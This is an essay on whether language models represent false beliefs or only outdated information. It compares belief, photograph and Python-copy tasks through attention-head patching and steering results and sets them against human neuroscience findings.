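Psychologists faced the same problem when testing children. A child who fails the Sally-Anne task may not understand false beliefs, or may just have trouble keeping two versions of a scene in mind. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik devised a comparison task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Someone takes a Polaroid picture of the marble in the basket, and Anne moves the marble to the box while the picture develops. The child is then asked where the marble is in the picture. The events are almost the same as in the Sally-Anne task, and the right answer is again the marble's old location.

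Young children did no better with photographs than with beliefs, but several studies found that autistic children did much better with photographs, which some researchers took as evidence of a difficulty specific to belief. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) reviews these results and the objections to them. The most important objection, from Josef Perner, is that an outdated photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows where the marble was, whereas Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. A child can answer the photograph question by remembering the earlier scene, without considering the present one.

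The objection also applies to language models. If a model treats beliefs and photographs alike, it may be tracking which version of the facts is older rather than whether anyone is mistaken.

### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues wrote matched prompts of three kinds: belief stories, photograph stories and short Python programs. In a belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the other version, she sees it move. The photograph stories replace Alice's view with a picture taken before or after the move. In the programs, the line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so `b` keeps its old contents when the program changes `a`, just as a false belief or an outdated photograph keeps the truck's old location. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name (an alias),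 so `b` changes too.

Sahin and colleagues copied each attention head's output at the last token of one prompt into another prompt and measured how much the answer changed. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, but had the same correct answer. Others differed only in the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the heads that mattered for the first kind of pair, which the researchers call divergence heads, were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Those that mattered for the second kind were in layers 36 to 46. When the belief stories differed in both ways, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98). The model seems to select which version to use before it retrieves the answer.

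Mostly the same heads did this for all three kinds of prompt. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the effects of a change in divergence correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. This counts against the idea that the model has merely memorised false-belief stories, since the Python programs don't contain such stories. The belief and photograph heads also overlapped in Gemma-2-27B.

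Similar locations don't guarantee similar signals, so the researchers also steered 22 of Qwen's divergence heads. For each head they computed the average difference between its outputs on up-to-date and out-of-date prompts, and added this direction while the model answered. They report the results in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For two answers A and B,

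logit(A) − logit(B) = ln [p(A) / p(B)]

so a shift of one logit multiplies the odds between the answers by about 2.7. On belief questions, directions taken from photographs shifted the preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits. Directions from belief stories shifted it by 20.9 and directions from code by 15.6. All these figures are relative to a random direction of the same length.

| Source of the direction | Effect on belief answers | Effect on photograph answers | Effect on code answers |
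|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits (100%) | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 23.2 logits (111%) | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 15.6 logits (75%) | 23% | 100% |

Each percentage compares a direction with the one derived from the same kind of prompt as the question. The researchers scaled every push to suit the task being tested, so the table compares the directions of the pushes, not their strengths.

In the first column, a direction taken from Qwen's activations on prompts that never mention a mind works at least as well on beliefs as the direction taken from beliefs themselves. Transfer is weaker in the other columns. Code directions had less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs, and neither belief-story nor photograph-story directions reached 40% on code. A single general signal should transfer about equally well between all the tasks, so the three tasks probably share one component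 and each add something of their own. There could also be a component specific to belief. When heads were tested individually, 49 had a significant effect in the belief stories and 19 in the photograph stories, although the thresholds differed and some belief conditions used more prompts.

A large shift in logits also doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues edited the residual stream after layer 41, using four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories. Subtracting this vector on false-belief stories moved the preference by 13.5 logits on average, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, presumably because the model had strongly favored the right answer. Adding it on true-belief stories moved the preference by only 5.4 logits, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%.

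### What the divergence signal might mean

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the first location in the text. Sahin and colleagues recognise that the shared direction could therefore mean "use the first location". In their Python prompts, they added filler before and after the code so that the correct answer was at the same position in both programs. The heads' effects stayed at roughly 90% or more of their usual size, so position in the prompt is not the explanation. But the old value still comes before the new one in every program, so this control doesn't rule out a rule such as "take the earlier of the two values".

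Another of their experiments suggests that "divergence" may be a slightly misleading name. If a program copies list a and then changes only the first item in a, the two lists still have the same second item, so a question about that item involves no mismatch. Yet the heads' outputs varied with whether the question was about the copy, and hardly at all with whether the item in question was out of date. For the heads selected on code, the correlation was 0.28 with the first factor and 0.02 with the second, each after controlling for the other.

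The signal could mean that the copy is wrong somewhere, or only that the answer should come from the copy. Neither is quite the same as judging a particular belief false. For example, Alice may be wrong about where the truck is but right about what it sells, and such a signal might be the same for both questions.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues looked at a wider range of contexts. A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, in Alice's belief, in a dream, yesterday, or "if things were different". Semanticists usually analyse these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules. In Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces, they all involve the same operation, in which a speaker opens a context and gives it facts of its own. Steele and colleagues wanted to know which view fits a language model better.

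They trained a subspace to control the colour that a model gives in one context, then used it unchanged in the others. Their transfer score is

transfer = (effect in other contexts − effect of a random subspace) / (effect in its own context − effect of a random subspace)

A score of 1 means that the subspace works as well in other contexts as in the one where it was trained. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.885 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.711 for Falcon3-3B. All three averages passed the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance, though some individual Qwen and Falcon runs did not. Subspaces transferred slightly better between belief and hypothetical contexts than between other pairs of context types, and those trained on paintings transferred worst.

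This looks like the same conclusion Sahin and colleagues reached by another method, but it needs more qualification. The training rewarded each subspace for bringing over the donor text's colour, so a subspace that simply carried "green" would also work across contexts. Steele and colleagues ruled this out with the different-colour check from their belief study, but only for paintings and only in Qwen models. The three models are also small, and models of about this size in the team's belief study could not reliably infer what Carol thinks from what she saw. The transfer scores therefore concern beliefs that the text states outright.

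Larger models can also keep two such contexts apart. When a text gave both what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the router for either belief had no effect on questions about the other, in Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and in OLMo-2-7B. A shared signal meaning "not reality" couldn't separate the two beliefs, so these models must also track which one a question is about.

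The study also did not include cases like Lois Lane's, which most clearly distinguish belief from other kinds of representation. Lois can believe something about Superman without believing it about Clark Kent, even though they are the same man, whereas any photograph of Superman is also a photograph of Clark Kent.

### Can a general mechanism represent a belief?

Someone who denies that these states represent beliefs can argue that they represent something more general. If the same pattern occurs when Alice's information, a photograph, or a Python list is out of date, then it should represent whatever the three cases have in common, which is something like "use the older version". On this view, calling it a representation of belief when the story is about Alice attributes psychological content that the pattern doesn't have.

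The reply is that a representation can be about a belief even if the mechanism behind it also handles other content. People use the same memory for a friend's birthday and a train's departure time, and they still remember facts about the friend. The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe (2006) makes a related point in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*: a mechanism devoted to other minds could not be enough to pass the false-belief task, because a child also has to follow the story, remember its parts and produce an answer. The question for Saxe is whether people have such a mechanism in addition to their general abilities. A model could likewise represent Alice's belief by combining a general mechanism for linking Alice, the truck and Elm Avenue in a record with a general signal to answer from that record.

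The reply seems right about the combination but wrong about the signal alone. A signal that indicates only "out of date" doesn't specify who is out of date, or about what. In Noor's story it would record only whether she missed the swap, so a probe using that signal alone would predict the protagonist label no better than chance. So although Sahin and colleagues' result shows that one part of the process behind false-belief answers is not specific to belief, it doesn't show what Zhu and colleagues' probes were decoding.

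Adding a name to the record isn't enough either, because a photograph can also be Alice's. The record has to behave like a belief. If someone tells Alice that the truck has moved, her belief should change but her photograph should not. Her belief should also guide where she drives, whereas the photograph should do so only if she trusts it. A general mechanism could reasonably be said to represent what Alice believes if it captured these differences, but not if it merely gave the right answers on standard stories.

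Sahin and colleagues conclude that general mechanisms contribute to the model's success, but add that failing to find a circuit specific to belief does not show that there is none.

### Beliefs and photographs in the human brain

Some of the main evidence that people have brain areas devoted to thinking about other minds comes from comparing beliefs with photographs. Volunteers in a scanner read, for example, that Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. In the matching photograph story, as *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* describes it, she takes a picture of the van before it moves. Several brain areas respond more to the belief stories. *Taking common ground into account* reports the areas usually found, including the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain.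 Saxe (2009), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, concludes that a group of regions "selectively and specifically" underlies theory of mind.

Others doubt how selective these regions are. Mitchell points out that a similar area on the right side is active when people redirect their attention in tasks with no social content. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, replied that earlier scans were too coarse and that finer ones separate two neighbouring regions. According to *False belief vs. false photographs* (2011), people also find the photograph stories harder than the belief stories, and the photograph stories put more load on working memory. Since activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as that load rises, the difference in activity between the two kinds of story may have little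 to do with minds.

An experiment by Apperly and colleagues also supports a shared ability. They tested 11 patients with brain damage on silent videos about two identical boxes, one of which hides an object. In the belief version, a woman looks into the boxes and leaves, a man swaps them, and she comes back and marks the wrong one. In the other version, she photographs the open boxes before the swap. To find the object, the patient has to treat the photograph as a misleading guide to the present, which partly answers Perner's objection. Patients with a selective impairment on false beliefs also had trouble with photographs, even though some did well on control tasks that made similar demands on memory and self-control.

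The clearest evidence that such content can be specific to belief comes from single neurons. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded 212 neurons in the frontal lobes of 11 people who heard short stories. In one, Tom leaves and "you" move a jar from the table to the cupboard. The activity of 49 neurons predicted whether Tom's belief was true or false, and together they did so with 78% accuracy. Only 11 of the 49 also distinguished true from false physical representations, such as pictures of the jar. A classifier trained on beliefs performed at chance (50%) on those physical trials. The neurons' activity also depended on what Tom knew, and indicated a true belief if he watched the move through a window.

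These neurons did the opposite of Qwen's divergence heads, whose photograph direction worked on beliefs at full strength. But the two studies measured different things. Jamali and colleagues selected neurons that responded to beliefs and then decoded their activity, so other neurons could still be doing a more general job. Sahin and colleagues measured effects on the model's answers. A closer comparison would be to train a classifier on the divergence heads' outputs in belief stories and test it on photographs. If it scored at chance, there would have to be another explanation for why the heads appear general.

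The human findings show that photographs make a demanding control, since a system can distinguish true from false beliefs with activity that is useless for telling whether a photograph is out of date. Models don't have to match these findings, because a model could represent beliefs without a part dedicated to them, as a person might.

### Stories in which a belief and an old photograph come apart

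Most of the stories so far have one character, one change and two possible answers. In such a story, "what she believes" and "how things were before" lead to the same reply. Sahin and colleagues suggest adding more candidate answers, more characters and repeated updates. Noor's pitcher can illustrate these changes, and one more in which the answer is an action:

| Story | Answer if the model tracks her belief | Answer from a simpler rule |
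|---|---|---|
| Noor misses the swap from oat to almond milk, and the question is what her coworker, who made the swap, thinks | Almond | Oat, if a signal that someone is out of date is not tied to Noor |
| Noor sees oat milk replaced by almond, then misses a second swap to soy | Almond | Oat, if the model uses the original state |
| Noor sees the swap to almond, and her coworker later tells her, wrongly, that the oat milk is back | Oat | Almond, if the model uses the last thing she saw, as a photograph would show it |
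| Noor misses the swap, and a customer who can't have nuts orders a latte | She will use the pitcher | She won't, if the model reasons from the facts |

There is already some evidence on the first row. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave OLMo-2-13B stories in which David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. Marta always knows where the wine is. Yet when the question was what Marta thinks, the model favoured the garage, and it leaned further towards the garage when David had missed the move than when he had seen it. This is what one would expect if the model had a signal that somebody's information is out of date but did not link it firmly to the right person. However, the word "thinks" by itself also pushed the model towards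 the old location, and they measured only the model's answers, so they could not trace the effect of David's ignorance to a particular signal.

The last row matters because a model can report a belief without using it to predict what someone does. Before its later stages of training, OLMo-2-13B did better than chance on David's false belief when the sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", but worse than chance when it began "David goes to get the wine from the". Further training markedly improved the second result. Sahin and colleagues asked where Alice would go to find the truck, which is a prediction of an action, but the answer is still just where she thinks the truck is. The latte is harder because the model has to combine Noor's belief with what she wants for her customer, and the answer doesn't name a kind of milk.

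Correct answers to all four stories would not be enough to show that the model represents belief, since it might use a different process for each. Researchers would also need to replace "oat" with "almond" in the state that supposedly holds Noor's belief. That should change the model's answers about Noor, including whether she will serve the customer, but not its answers about her coworker or about a photograph of the pitcher.
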